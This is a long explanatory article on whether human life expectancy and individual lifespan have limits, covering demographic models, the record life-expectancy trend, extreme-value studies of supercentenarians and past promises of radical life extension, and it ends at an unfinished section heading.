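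H = −∫ s(x) ln s(x) dx / ∫ s(x) dx

Here s(x) is the chance of surviving from birth to age x, and the lower integral is life expectancy at birth. If the death rate at every age falls by a small share ε, the chance of surviving to age x becomes s(x) to the power 1 − ε, which is approximately s(x) − ε · s(x) ln s(x). Adding this up over all ages shows that life expectancy rises by the share ε · H, so a 1% cut in all death rates raises it by H per cent.

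The product s ln s is zero when s is 0 or 1, so H is low in a population where almost everyone survives to old age and then dies within a narrow range of ages. Rich countries have moved in this direction. In the toy population of 1,000 births from the first section, cutting the risks of dying in the first three age bands by a tenth adds 3.4 years to life expectancy in the "before" version, but only 2.7 years in the "after" version. The gain is smaller because fewer people die young in the "after" version, so the same proportional cut saves fewer people with most of their lives ahead of them.

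Vaupel's reply, which he had first worked out in 1986, was that a steady fall in death rates of N% a year adds about N years to life expectancy per decade in countries where people already live long. The rule follows from Gompertz's formula, h(x) = a · exp(bx). Halving the death rate at every age gives

½ · a · exp(bx) = a · exp(b(x − ln 2 / b))

which is the postponement of ln 2 / b years described earlier, or 6.9 years with b at 0.1. When few people die before old age, moving the whole curve of risks 6.9 years to the right also moves the average age at death by about 6.9 years.

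If death rates fall gradually, by a share ρ each year, the curve also moves to the right, by ρ/b years per calendar year. With ρ at 1% and b at 0.1, this is 0.1 years per calendar year, or one year per decade. An annual decline of N% moves the curve N years per decade only if b is close to 0.1. In recent American data b is slightly lower, so each 1% of annual decline moves the curve a little more than one year per decade.

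Equal gains in life expectancy then require equal proportional cuts in death rates. Raising life expectancy from 85 to 90 takes a 39% cut at every age, and the steps from 90 to 95 and from 95 to 100 each take a further 39% off the remaining rates. At a life expectancy of 100, death rates are 22% of their original level. H falls along the way only because it expresses the gain from a 1% cut as a percentage of an ever longer life. The gain in years stays at about 0.1.

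Olshansky is right that as a country moves from high mortality to low, each percentage cut in death rates adds fewer years of life expectancy than the one before. He is wrong if he means that the gains must keep shrinking indefinitely, because they stop shrinking once early deaths are rare. Vaupel's rule is correct for countries that have reached that point, but using it to forecast life expectancy requires a forecast of death rates. The rule gives the effect of a steady N% decline in death rates but no reason to expect one. That decline would also have to extend to people over 100, whose death rates have barely changed so far.

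The rule cannot explain the straight line of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries either. In the Swedish volume, Ronald Lee calculated how fast death rates had fallen at each age among Swedish women between 1861 and 1961, then simulated what would have happened if each rate had fallen steadily at its average pace. The simulated life expectancy rose quickly at first and then slowed, far from a straight line. Actual life expectancy kept rising steadily because death rates among the old began to fall faster just as the gains among the young were running out. Lee could not explain why the two changes offset each other so well, so he saw no reason to assume that they would continue to do so, or that they would stop.

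With b at 0.1, a country's death rates must fall by about 2.4% a year for its life expectancy to rise by 0.243 years per calendar year. Japan was achieving roughly that when Oeppen and Vaupel wrote. Its death rates were falling by the 3% a year already mentioned for women in their eighties and, according to *Biodemographic Trajectories of Longevity*, by about 2% a year for those in their nineties.

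### Early signs of a bend

Lee had expected record life expectancy to trace a tilted S, with slow gains at first, then faster ones, then slower ones again. He found a faint S when he fitted a flexible curve to the data. The yearly gain in the women's record more than doubled between 1840 and about 1925, then fell substantially. With lighter smoothing of the same data, he thought one could argue for either a line or a curve. The straight line's very high r² does not settle the question, because almost any series that climbs steadily for 160 years will lie close to a straight line.

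Some of the early data are also doubtful. The New Zealand figures are unrepresentative, and the Norwegian ones include years in the mid-nineteenth century when Norway did not register all deaths. Vallin and Meslé (2009), in *The Segmented Trend Line of Highest Life Expectancies*, removed the problematic figures, added other countries and extended the series to cover 1750 to 2005. They concluded that the line was several segments with different slopes, each corresponding to a major advance in health. Spijker and colleagues later updated the segments to 2019.

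| Analysis | Period | Yearly gain in women's record life expectancy |
|---|---|---|
| Oeppen and Vaupel | 1840–2000 | 0.243 years |
| Lee | 1840–1900 | 0.24 |
| | 1900–1950 | 0.27 |
| | 1950–2000 | 0.23 |
| Vallin and Meslé | 1885–1960 | 0.32 |
| | 1960–2005 | 0.23 |
| Spijker and colleagues | 1870–1960 | 0.31 |
| | 1960–2009 | 0.23 |
| | 2009–2019 | 0.15 |

Vaupel and colleagues correctly replied that the slope of 0.23 since 1960 is consistent with the original line. But if Vallin and Meslé are right about the earlier period, the record's rise had already slowed by more than a quarter around 1960, and the long average of 0.243 does not show it. Vallin and Meslé forecast that progress would probably slow further as it came to depend on older and older people, unless a new breakthrough lengthened the human lifespan. They thought forecasters should spend less effort extrapolating the line and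 more anticipating the next major advance.

The rise in men's record life expectancy had slowed more clearly. In Lee's figures, the rate fell from 0.26 years per calendar year in 1900–1950 to 0.15 in 1950–2000.

The statistician Juha Alho asked whether the line helps to forecast life expectancy in any particular country. He compared women's life expectancy in 19 industrialised countries between the early 1950s and the late 1990s, then set Japan aside because it behaved so differently from the others. The remaining 18 were on average 2.0 years below the line at the start and 3.9 years below it at the end. Denmark went from just under the line to six years below it. The 18 countries' average gain fell from 0.23 years per calendar year before the late 1970s to 0.18 afterwards. The volume's editors summarised the pattern as a tendency for the trends of leading countries to "bend down" over time.

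Tommy Bengtsson, who edited the volume with Edward Palmer, suggested a reason. Countries that take over the lead have had relatively few old people, who survived harder times and can receive more care per person. As their numbers grow, the advantage disappears.

Alho's forecasts for 2050 vary widely depending on how a short run of data is extrapolated. Starting from the late 1990s, life expectancy in the 18 countries would rise by 10.3 years if their average pace since 1950 continued, 7.5 at their most recent pace, 5.9 if the yearly gain kept shrinking by a constant percentage, and 4.0 if it shrank by a constant amount. The straight line of record life expectancy implied a rise of 12.5 years. The two forecasts with shrinking gains fitted the past best, though Alho did not regard ten data points as decisive.

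One of these models also implies a ceiling, because if the yearly gain shrinks by a constant percentage for ever, the total remaining gain is finite. Alho estimated the upper limit for the 18 countries at 94.3 years, but the 95% confidence interval extended up to 112.7. The fifty years of data suggested that gains were shrinking but were far from sufficient to locate the limit.

Bongaarts (2006), in *How long will we live?*, made a middle forecast by splitting life expectancy in 16 high-income countries into parts. Deaths among the young and deaths unrelated to ageing had become so rare that reducing them further would add almost nothing. Deaths from ageing were still falling, faster than before 1950, and he saw no sign of a limit. Counting only the gains from fewer deaths from ageing, he expected life expectancy to rise by about 1.5 years per decade, about 60% as fast as the record line.

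### The line after 2000

Japanese women had a life expectancy of 84.6 years in 2000. Extending the line from there at 0.243 years per calendar year gives 89.5 for 2020 and 90.7 for 2025.

| Population of women | Year | Extended line | Actual | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 2020 | 89.5 | about 87.7 | 1.8 |
| Japan | 2025 | 90.7 | 87.33 | 3.4 |
| Hong Kong | most recent | 90.7 | about 88 | 2.7 |

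Japanese women's life expectancy rose by 2.7 years over 25 years, or 0.11 years per calendar year, instead of the 6.1 years the straight line implied. By Vaupel's rule, that corresponds to death rates falling by about 1% a year, while staying on the line required 2.4%.

COVID-19 explains part of the shortfall. Life expectancy in Japan peaked in 2020 and then fell. In 2025 it rose by 0.20 years for women, the first increase in two years, partly because fewer people died from COVID-19, according to News On Japan's *Japan Life Expectancy Rises for Both Men and Women*. But the 2020 figure was already 1.8 years below the line, a little over half of the present shortfall. If life expectancy for Japanese women had kept rising after 2020 at the 0.15 years per calendar year that Spijker and colleagues measured for the preceding decade, it would now be about 2.2 years below the line. By that estimate,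 the pandemic and its aftermath account for roughly a third of the shortfall.

Including Hong Kong brings the record closer to the line, but still leaves it below. No other country has overtaken Japan, although Oeppen and Vaupel's account suggests that one should when the leader slows. Japanese women have ranked first for 41 years. South Korean and Spanish women are close behind, but if either group took the lead now, the record would still be well below the line.

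Men's record life expectancy has fallen less far below its trend line than women's has. The men's record was about 78 or 79 years in 2000, and an increase of 0.222 years per calendar year would have brought it to about 84 by 2025. Swedish men had the highest life expectancy that year, at 82.52 years, according to La Télé's *Longévité au Japon* (2026).

Record life expectancy now looks very unlikely to reach 100 in the early 2060s. Japanese women's life expectancy would have to rise by about a third of a year per calendar year from 2025, three times its pace since 2000. At the old pace of 0.243 years per calendar year it would reach 100 in about 2077, and at 0.15 in about 2110.

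More cautious extrapolations have held up better. Bongaarts forecast a gain of 1.5 years per decade, which was close to the record's pace in the decade before the pandemic, though his forecast was for rich countries in general. Oeppen and Vaupel also cited a projection that Shripad Tuljapurkar, Nan Li and Carl Boe had made in 2000 by extending the fall in death rates at each age since 1950. It put Japanese life expectancy for both sexes at 90.9 years in 2050, with a 90% range of 87.6 to 94.2. From the 2025 midpoint of 84.3, life expectancy in Japan would have to rise by 0.26 years per calendar year to reach the central figure, but by only 0.13 to reach the bottom of the range. The actual figure may well fall within the range, near its lower end.

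By 2021, the advocates of the line had moved towards wider forecast ranges. Vaupel and colleagues applied six extrapolation methods to four countries and compared the results with the official forecasts. The results for 2070 ranged from 91.7 to 97.2 years for French women, 91.3 to 102.8 for Japanese women and 85.7 to 94.1 for American women. Only two of the six methods put American women within the 92.5 to 101.5 range that the 2002 paper had derived from the line.

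Oeppen and Vaupel had written that the rise in record life expectancy should be slowing if life expectancy were near its maximum, and that the rise was not slowing. It is slowing now, so one of their main arguments against a nearby limit no longer holds. The slowdown alone is not evidence for a limit, because gains would also shrink if medicine made slower progress against the diseases of old age for a few decades. Alho's wide interval also shows that a slowing trend is a poor guide to where it will end.

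### Olshansky's 2024 test

Olshansky returned to the question in 2024 with three co-authors in *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century*. They used death rates from 1990 to 2019, so the pandemic does not affect their results, for the eight countries with the longest-lived populations (Australia, France, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland), Hong Kong and the United States. They defined radical life extension as a gain of 0.3 years per calendar year, looked for any such acceleration, and found that gains had slowed since 1990.

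The threshold for radical life extension is higher than the slope of the 2002 line, so the absence of radical life extension does not by itself refute the line. Record life expectancy has sustained that pace before. Spijker and colleagues put its slope at 0.31 between 1870 and 1960. Falling mortality among the young made that pace possible, and those gains cannot be repeated.

University of Illinois Chicago's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*, the press release for the study, reports an average gain of only six and a half years since 1990 in the longest-living populations. Over 29 years, that is 0.22 years per calendar year, almost as fast as the old record line. But the average includes populations that were catching up, so it is a poor measure of how fast the record rose. The smaller gains later in the period and the slow growth of the record itself are stronger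 evidence of a slowdown.

The study most directly challenges Christensen and colleagues on the chance of reaching 100. Olshansky and his co-authors think this chance is unlikely to exceed 15% for women and 5% for men unless medicine can slow ageing itself. Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough* quotes passages in which they report that mortality after 65 fell by 30.2% between 1990 and 2019 and argue that another fall of that size would raise survival to 100 only slightly.

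A rough check can start from Oeppen and Vaupel's 2002 estimate that a 65-year-old Japanese woman had a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 100. If death rates at every age after 65 fell by 30.2%, her chance would rise to 12% (0.05 to the power 0.698). After three such falls, which would take 87 years at the 1990–2019 pace, it would be 36%. So Olshansky is right that the recent pace is too slow for most of today's newborns to reach 100. But a lasting cap of 15% requires a more pessimistic assumption than the recent pace, namely that death rates at 90 and above will continue to fall much less than those at 70.

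Other researchers disagreed mainly about how to read the slowdown. Jan Vijg, a geneticist at Albert Einstein College of Medicine who was not involved in the study, said in Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* that the approach and conclusion "make perfect sense". Dmitri Jdanov and Domantas Jasilionis compared optimistic and pessimistic scenarios in the journal that published the study, and later work cites them as expecting the long rise to continue. Fight Aging!, a blog that campaigns for life extension, accepted that progress has been too slow but objected to extending that judgement to the whole century. The study leaves room for this objection, because it describes research on ageing as a reason for optimism about a second longevity revolution. Its forecast therefore applies to a world in which that research does not succeed.

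### The same question for people born from 1939 to 2000

A few bad years can make period life expectancy dip or stall, so *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) studies cohorts of women in 23 rich countries. Among women born between 1900 and 1938, the highest cohort life expectancy rose by 0.46 years per birth year. That is nearly twice the slope of the period line, because each cohort also benefits from progress made later in its members' lives. If the trend had continued, women born in 1980 would be the first to live to 100 on average.

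Most people born after 1938 are still alive, so Andrade and colleagues had to forecast the rest of their lives. According to the French demographic institute INED, this means projecting perhaps 20 more years for people born in 1940, who have already lived 85, and 80 more for those born in 2000, who have lived 25. The researchers used six methods, including the standard extrapolation of death rates at each age and the United Nations' projections. All six produced slower gains in life expectancy, of 0.22 to 0.29 years per year of birth, which is 37% to 52% below the earlier pace. For the median country the reduction was 44% to 58%. None of the methods projected an average lifespan of 100 years for any cohort born by 2000.

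Demographers' forecasts have often been too low, so the slowdown could be an artefact of the forecasting methods. To test this, the researchers used five of the six methods to forecast how long women born between 1919 and 1938 would live, as if the outcome were unknown (the UN's method was not available for that period). Several of the forecasts were too low. They then compared each method's average error with the gap between its forecast for the 1939–1958 cohorts and the old trend. For the standard Lee–Carter method, the past error was 2.37 years and the gap 3.01, so a repeat of the old bias would explain 79% of the apparent slowdown. For the most accurate method, a smoothing technique called CP-splines, the error was 0.36 years and the gap 2.75, so the same bias would explain only 13%. The test therefore still supports a slowdown, but it gives good reason to trust the milder estimate of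 37%, which came from CP-splines, more than the larger ones.

The researchers also worked out which ages were responsible. They used Switzerland, often the leading country in their forecasts, and compared the average gain from one birth year to the next.

| Age | Yearly gain, born 1900–1938 | Yearly gain, born 1939–2000 | Share of the slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 0.24 years | 0.07 | 54% |
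| 5–20 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 16% |
| 20–40 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 18% |
| 40–60 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 7% |
| Over 60 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 5% |
| All ages | 0.52 | 0.20 | 100% |

More than half of the slowdown comes from children under five, and 70% from people under 20. Every cohort in the study has already passed those ages, so this part of the result is observed rather than forecast. Doubling the forecast pace of improvement at all ages raised the Swiss gain only from 0.20 to 0.32 years per year of birth.

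The table also shows that people over 60 account for hardly any of the slowdown, and that their contribution is almost entirely a forecast. The result mostly confirms that the gains from saving children have run out, which both sides of the entropy dispute accept. It does not show that progress among the old must slow.

It may not even rule out the 2009 forecast for the longest-lived country. Rough arithmetic from the published slopes and gaps suggests that women born there in 2000 will live between 93 and 98 years on average. The age that half of them reach should be a few years higher, because a few early deaths pull the average down. Under the most favourable method, about half of those women could still reach 100. Christensen and colleagues had made that forecast for men and women together, and for countries as far below the record as the United States.

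## Claims that individual lifespan has a maximum

The claim that no individual can live beyond a certain age has never been clearly refuted, unlike most ceilings on average life expectancy. Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman from Arles, lived from 21 February 1875 to 4 August 1997, or 122 years and 164 days. In the 29 years since her death, nobody has come within three years of her age. The next-oldest person, Kane Tanaka of Japan, died in 2022 at 119, according to The Connexion's *Jeanne Calment*.

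A longevity record that stands for decades is not proof of a limit, since an earlier one stood even longer than the current one before it was broken. Lenart, Aburto and colleagues list the past holders in *The Human Longevity Record May Hold for Decades*. Delina Filkins became the oldest woman on record in 1926 and died in 1928 at 113. Nobody passed her age until late 1980, almost 55 years after she took the record and 52 after her death. The next two records lasted about four and a half and five years, and Calment has held the current one since May 1990. Someone who argued in 1975 that half a century without a new record pointed to a limit of about 114 would have been wrong by at least eight years.

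### The plateau at 115

Dong, Milholland and Vijg made the best-known recent case for a maximum in *Evidence for a limit to human lifespan* (2016). They plotted the highest age at death in each year from 1968 to 2006 among 534 people in France, Japan, Britain and the United States who had died at 110 or older. The plot rose until the early 1990s and then seemed to level off, so they split it at 1995 and fitted a straight line to each part. The yearly maximum rose by 0.15 years per calendar year before 1995 and fell by 0.28 afterwards, but with only twelve points, the fall was not statistically distinguishable from no change (p = 0.27).

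They concluded that the age of the oldest person to die each year had reached a plateau at 114.9 years. This is a typical yearly maximum, which Calment exceeded by more than seven years. Their bound on individual lifespan was 125 years, and they calculated that the chance of anyone dying at over that age in a given year was less than 1 in 10,000.

Critics objected mainly to the data after 1995. The highest age in a group depends on how many people are in it, and the four countries had supplied records for different periods. *Human life is unlimited* (Rootzén and Zholud, 2017) points out that the French and American records stopped in 2003, so the yearly number of deaths in the combined data dropped after peaking at 42. At the death rates the paper estimates, the oldest of 40 people who reach 110 would die at 115.7 on average, and the oldest of 10 at 113.9. A shrinking sample could therefore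 lower the maximum even if human lifespan had not changed.

Newman and Easteal (2017), in *The dynamic upper limit of human lifespan*, repeated the analysis with a worldwide list kept by the Gerontology Research Group, a volunteer body that checks claims of extreme age. The yearly maximum declined significantly after 1995 (p = 0.03), but the decline disappeared when they removed Calment (p = 0.9). She died at 122, two years after the split, which raised the start of the trend line and made the later years look like a decline. The lower-ranked ages in each year, which depend less on one exceptional person, had all risen since 1995.

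Dong and colleagues also reported that survival gains since 1900 were greatest around age 100 and much smaller at older ages. Newman and Easteal traced this result to rounding. The life tables give survivors out of 100,000 as whole numbers, so many entries at the highest ages round to zero, and the original analysis apparently treated those zeros as ones. When Newman and Easteal used unrounded figures, the drop in survival gains disappeared.

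Milholland, Dong and Vijg (2018) replied in *The shortness of human life constitutes its limit* that the break also appears in individual countries. In France the slope changed from about 0.2 to −0.3, and in England and Wales it fell by more than two-thirds. They conceded that the American maximum had kept rising, and Japan had no data from before the split. The French evidence is weak because the later line covers only nine years and Calment died in the third. The claim of a trend break does not hold up against these criticisms, but a maximum may still exist.

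### What extreme-value analysis can find

Engineers who design flood defences need to estimate the height of floods larger than any on record. They use extreme-value analysis, which fits a curve only to the highest observations and extends it beyond them. Applied to lifespans, the method starts from a threshold such as 110 and models the chance that a person who reaches it will live at least x more years:

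S(x) = (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ, the shape parameter, determines whether the curve has an endpoint. The death rate x years past the threshold is 1/(σ + ξx). If ξ is negative, the denominator shrinks with age and reaches zero at x = −σ/ξ, where the death rate becomes infinite and nobody survives. If ξ is zero, the death rate is constant past the threshold, and if ξ is positive, it falls with age. In both of these cases, lifespan has no maximum.

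One fit to Japanese data above age 110 gives σ = 1.546 and ξ = −0.108, which puts the endpoint at 110 + 1.546/0.108 = 124.3 years. But small changes in ξ change the endpoint greatly. For Italians over 105, ξ is about −0.05 and the endpoint is about 138. For Italians over 108, ξ is about −0.01, which would put the endpoint beyond 200, and the margin of error for ξ easily includes zero.

The choice of age threshold explains much of the disagreement between studies. Einmahl and colleagues analysed about 285,000 Dutch residents who had died at 92 or older and reported "compelling statistical evidence" of a finite lifespan. Milholland and colleagues cite this study in support of their own view and give its highest estimates of the maximum lifespan as 125 years for men and 124 for women. They also cite a Belgian study of 46,666 people who died at 95 or older, which estimated maximums of 115 for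 men and 123 for women.

Belzile, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Human mortality at extreme age*, note that 97% of the Dutch group had died by the age of 101. The risk of death is still climbing steeply in the nineties, and a curve fitted mostly to those ages continues the climb until it reaches an endpoint. When Belzile, Davison and colleagues (2021), in *Is there a cap on longevity?*, refitted the Dutch data with higher and higher age thresholds, ξ rose steadily towards zero and seemed to be positive by 107. Even large numbers of deaths at 95 provide little evidence about the risk at 115, which weakens Milholland and colleagues' argument that studies of more than 300,000 people must outweigh one with only nine people over 115.

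Researchers also have to correct for how the records were collected. A database typically includes people who died between two dates. Anyone who turned 110 shortly before the second date and lived to 116 is missing, because they were still alive when collection ended. Rootzén and Zholud show that the data for Japan give an endpoint of 116.0 years if the analysis ignores this omission, but no endpoint if it accounts for it.

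Their main analysis used 566 carefully checked lifespans from the International Database on Longevity, which researchers compile from official records. They estimated ξ at −0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.06, so the data were compatible with lifespan having no maximum. They detected no difference in survival after 110 between men and women, between earlier and later deaths, or between Japan and the West, although about ten times as many women as men reach that age.

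Milholland and colleagues rightly objected that failing to find a maximum does not prove that none exists. Belzile and colleagues therefore asked in 2020 how often their test would have detected one. They combined the international database with newer Italian and French records, simulated populations with a known maximum, and ran the test on each. It detected a maximum of 125 years in 96% of simulations, one of 130 in 80% and one of 135 in 64%. Since the real data showed no sign of a maximum, they concluded that one below about 130 years is unlikely. The test could easily have missed a maximum of 140 or 150.

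Their 2021 review combined records from more countries and estimated the maximum directly at three thresholds.

| Ages included | Estimated maximum | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Over 105 | about 135 | 131 to 143 |
| Over 108 | about 147 | 133 to more than 180 |
| Over 110 | more than 180, if finite | 131 to no upper limit |

The first row does have a finite interval, but the paper treats it as unreliable because the risk of death is still rising between 105 and 108. The lower limits hardly differ between rows, and all are above Calment's age. The combined data include the Dutch and Japanese records, which nobody had validated, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

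### Even odds after 110

With ξ at zero the risk of death stays constant, which demographers call a mortality plateau. Studies disagree slightly about where it begins. An analysis of Italian records by Barbi and colleagues in 2018 put it at about 105, while Belzile and colleagues found that the risk levels off at around 108 or 109. They agree more closely about its height. Rootzén and Zholud put the chance of surviving another year after 110 at 47%, and Belzile and colleagues put it at 49% after 108. (The abstract of Rootzén and Zholud's paper mistakenly gives 47% as the risk of dying.)

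A group's death rate can level off even while each member's risk of dying keeps rising with age. One explanation is that frail people die first, so the survivors are increasingly robust, which offsets the rise in individual risk. Rootzén and Zholud doubt this explanation because the mix of frail and robust people should differ between countries and periods, but they found no corresponding differences in mortality.

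At even odds each year, survival from 110 works like repeated coin tosses. The table follows 1,000 people.

| Age | Expected survivors | Chance for one person aged 110 |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1,000 | certain |
| 112 | 250 | 1 in 4 |
| 115 | 31 | 1 in 32 |
| 118 | 4 | 1 in 256 |
| 120 | 1 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 122.45 (Calment) | 0.18 | about 1 in 5,600 |
| 130 | 0.001 | about 1 in a million |

Small changes in the yearly chance of survival compound over ten years. If that chance is 47% instead of 50%, about 1 in 2,000 people aged 110 will reach 120, rather than about 1 in 1,000.

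These odds make Calment unusual but not impossible. Lenart and colleagues counted 1,049 people who had turned 110 early enough to have reached her age by September 2017. The chance that at least one would reach it was 17%. If the risk of death had instead kept growing by 10% a year after 110, as it does at younger ages, each person's chance would have been about 1 in 12 million. The chance that any of the 1,049 would reach her age would have been less than 1 in 10,000. They take her lifespan as evidence that the risk levels off.

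### Errors in recorded ages

The same calculation can support the opposite conclusion. If the risk of death never levels off, a lifespan of 122 is so improbable that an error in the records is the more likely explanation. In late 2018, Russian researchers argued that the woman who died in 1997 was Calment's daughter Yvonne, who had taken her mother's identity. Swiss and French researchers then re-examined the case using historical records and mathematical modelling and confirmed Calment's age, according to the University of Geneva's *Jeanne Calment was indeed the oldest human being*.

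The plateau does not depend on her. Rootzén and Zholud reached the same conclusions without her, and removing her barely changed the estimates of Belzile and colleagues. A more general objection is that a small number of wrong ages throughout the data could create a false plateau. According to an article quoted in Fight Aging!'s *The Broad Prevalence of Bad Epidemiological Data for Exceptional Human Life Expectancy* (2026), people whose recorded age is too high are biologically younger than the others in their group, so they are more likely to survive each year and their share of the group keeps growing.

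Suppose that 1 in 10,000 women recorded as 85 is really 75, and that the true risk of death follows Gompertz's rule at every age, at the level and slope of recent American data. By a rough calculation, about 1 in 50 of the women who survive to a recorded age of 110 would really be ten years younger, as would about two in five at 115. The recorded death rate would then rise more slowly than the true one, and with more errors at the start it could look flat.

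Errors on that scale are plausible in ordinary population data. According to the same article, 5 to 10% of Americans misstate their age in the census, often because they don't know it. The international database therefore includes people over 110 only after their documents have been checked individually, ideally against a birth or baptism record and early census entries. These checks should catch most honest mistakes, but they are much less likely to catch someone who has taken over another person's identity, because the documents would be genuine.

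The agreement between countries is some evidence against the objection. If errors produced the plateau, its height should vary with the quality of each country's records, but the estimates of yearly survival for Italy, France and the international database are all close to 50%. French men are an exception. Only about 33% of them survive each year after 108, which Belzile and colleagues suspect is due to a data problem or chance. The plateau seems more likely than not to be real, but the evidence comes from a few thousand people at most, very few of whom lived past 115.

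### A limit in practice

Milholland and colleagues argued that the dispute matters less than it seems. Under the coin-toss model, a person of 110 has a chance of just under 1 in a trillion of reaching 150, the age at issue in a wager between the biologist Steven Austad and Olshansky. They compared calling such a lifespan unlimited to calling roulette winnings unlimited because a gambler who keeps betting on black has the same 48.7% chance of doubling the money on every spin. They proposed the term "effective limit" for the age at which the chance of survival falls below a stated threshold, and put it at 125 for a threshold of 1 in 10,000.

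They added that a hard limit was never part of their 2016 paper. That is hard to reconcile with its abstract, which describes maximum lifespan as "fixed and subject to natural constraints". Still, the two sides' forecasts are close. Rootzén and Zholud, who see no formal limit, predicted that the highest age at death in Western Europe, North America and Japan between 2018 and 2042 would probably fall between 119 and 128. Their central estimates gave about a 3% chance of a maximum below that range and 3% of one above it. Under less favourable assumptions, those chances rose to as much as 23% and 19%. The maximum has already passed 119, with Tanaka's death in 2022.

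A practical limit on lifespan would rise if more people reached 110, but a formal one would not. If nobody can live past 125, no increase in the number of 110-year-olds will produce a person of 126. If the yearly risk of death after 110 is constant at 50%, each doubling of their number adds about a year to the expected highest age among them. Raising that age from Calment's 122 to 130 would take about 190 times as many people. Medicine could also lower the risk itself. At a yearly risk of 40%, the chance of getting from 110 to 120 would rise from 1 in 1,024 to about 1 in 165.

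### When the record might fall

Even if lifespan has no limit, Calment's record may stand for a long time. The oldest living person in August 2026 was Ethel Caterham, who was born on 21 August 1909, according to CP24's *World’s oldest person Ethel Caterham celebrates 117th birthday* (2026). Neither she nor anyone younger could pass Calment before February 2032. On her 117th birthday, Caterham's chance of passing Calment was about 1 in 44, assuming a 50% chance of surviving each year.

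Lenart and colleagues estimated that the chance of someone breaking Calment's lifespan record would not reach 50% until about 2045. They assumed that the number of people turning 110, who would each need to live another twelve and a half years to break the record, would grow by about 7% a year. They also calculated that, on the day Calment died, the chance of anyone breaking her record by September 2017 was only 20%.

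Vaupel, one of Lenart's co-authors, also worked on a forecast in which the record falls sooner. *Human lifespan records are not remarkable but their durations are* (Medford and Vaupel, 2019) considers how long records last as well as how high they are. A summary from their research centre, CPop, *Can we expect any time soon a break in the longest lifespan*, gives Calment's record a 25% chance of lasting until 2019 and about a 20% chance of lasting until 2050. Lenart and colleagues had given it an 80% chance of lasting until 2017, so such forecasts are very uncertain even among researchers who see no sign of a limit.

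According to a forecast summarised by FoundMyFitness, someone will almost certainly break Calment's longevity record this century. The forecast gives an 89% chance that someone will reach 126, but only a 13% chance that anyone will reach 130.

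## Promises of radical life extension and what came of them

Forecasts that someone will break Calment's record assume that the risk of death at the highest ages changes slowly, if at all. Promises of radical life extension assume a treatment that slows or reverses ageing, so today's death rates do not constrain them. Most people who made these promises meant decades of extra life, or youth restored to the old, and a few meant centuries. Not many had in mind anything like Olshansky's threshold of 0.3 years per calendar year.

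### Gland treatments from 1889

In 1889 the physiologist Charles-Édouard Brown-Séquard, then 72, injected himself with an extract from the testicles of young dogs and guinea pigs. He reported more strength and a more active mind and said he felt 30 years younger, but he died five years later.

Brown-Séquard did not say how much longer anyone would live, so others could judge his claim only by trying to repeat the effect. They seemed to succeed at first, but a decline followed the burst of energy.

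Some doctors had rejected the extract before there was good evidence either way. *The Elixir of Life*, a medical editorial from September 1889, gave no weight to the failures reported so far, because novices had done the experiments. It called the theory absurd in itself and said that postponing old age was as irrational as postponing puberty by artificial means. The editorial was right about the extract, but the same reasoning would have ruled out the drugs that now postpone puberty in children who enter it too early.

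Surgeons then sought a longer-lasting effect. Eugen Steinach, an Austrian physiologist, tied off sperm ducts. From 1919 Leo Stanley, a prison doctor in California, transplanted testicles from executed men. In France, Serge Voronoff used slices of monkey testicle because human glands were scarce. Some patients looked and behaved younger for a while and then aged quickly. As the failures mounted, doctors turned against the operations.

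The work was useful in other ways. Longevity History's *A History of Life-extensionism* traces much of the early development of endocrinology, the study of hormones, to attempts at radical life extension. Hormone replacement became a standard treatment, though it did not do what Brown-Séquard had hoped.

### Expert surveys in the 1960s

The first promises with dates came from surveys of experts. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) described one conducted at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, using the Delphi method. Experts answered questionnaires separately, saw a summary of the others' answers and reasons, and then answered again. For each possible breakthrough, the researchers worked out the year by which each expert gave it a 50% chance of happening, and reported the median.

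One item was "chemical control of the aging process permitting extension of life span by 50 years". The panel reached a virtual consensus that this would happen and disagreed only about when. Gordon and Helmer listed the breakthroughs in order of their median dates, and the items just before and after this one both have a median of 2020, so the panel's date for it was about 2020 as well. (At least one later chart gives 2050, which would mean the forecast is not yet due.)

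Nobody had achieved the predicted life extension by 2020, when Bauman reviewed the study for RAND in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020). The experts surveyed had correctly predicted oral contraceptives, artificial organs and automatic translation. A single miss at even odds is also weak evidence about the panel's calibration. For both neighbouring items, at least a quarter of the experts answered "never", which the median does not show.

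*Medicines in the 1990s*, a 1969 survey by Britain's Office of Health Economics, predicted that by 1990 "the ageing process will be delayed and even partially reversed", further increasing the average lifespan. It gave no probability. Its assumptions of continued economic growth and political stability broadly held in Britain, but the prediction failed. Average lifespan did rise by 1990, but this was because fewer people died of particular diseases, and no treatment had reversed ageing.

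The British panel used a modified Delphi method with a single round of comments. Reviewers struck out about half a dozen forecasts as technically invalid but kept the one on ageing. That entry is two sentences long and mentions no disagreement, while the entry on cancer runs to a page and gives both optimistic and pessimistic views. According to the booklet's preface, some of the forecasts are very general. The chapter on veterinary medicine, prepared without specialists in the field, suggests that non-experts find it easier to be dogmatic than people who know the detailed problems. The entry on ageing reads as if non-experts had been dogmatic there too.

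According to press reports, a 1968 RAND panel gave a similar timetable, now past, in which people would probably live to 100 by 2000 and doctors could control ageing by 2025.

Leon Kass of the US National Academy of Sciences was more careful in 1971. According to Sullivan's *Longer life span, mainly for the affluent*, he said that research pursued "full tilt" might add 20 to 40 years to the useful lifespan of some people by the end of the century. That has not happened either, but nobody defined "full tilt", so Kass could still argue that the research effort fell short of it.

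Not everyone shared this optimism. Time's *The Futurists*, an essay from the same decade as the surveys, reported that even the most optimistic experts saw no real sign that people would learn enough about ageing to extend the average life far beyond 70 to 80 years. Citing only the boldest forecasts would make the experts of the 1960s look worse than they were.

### How escape velocity works

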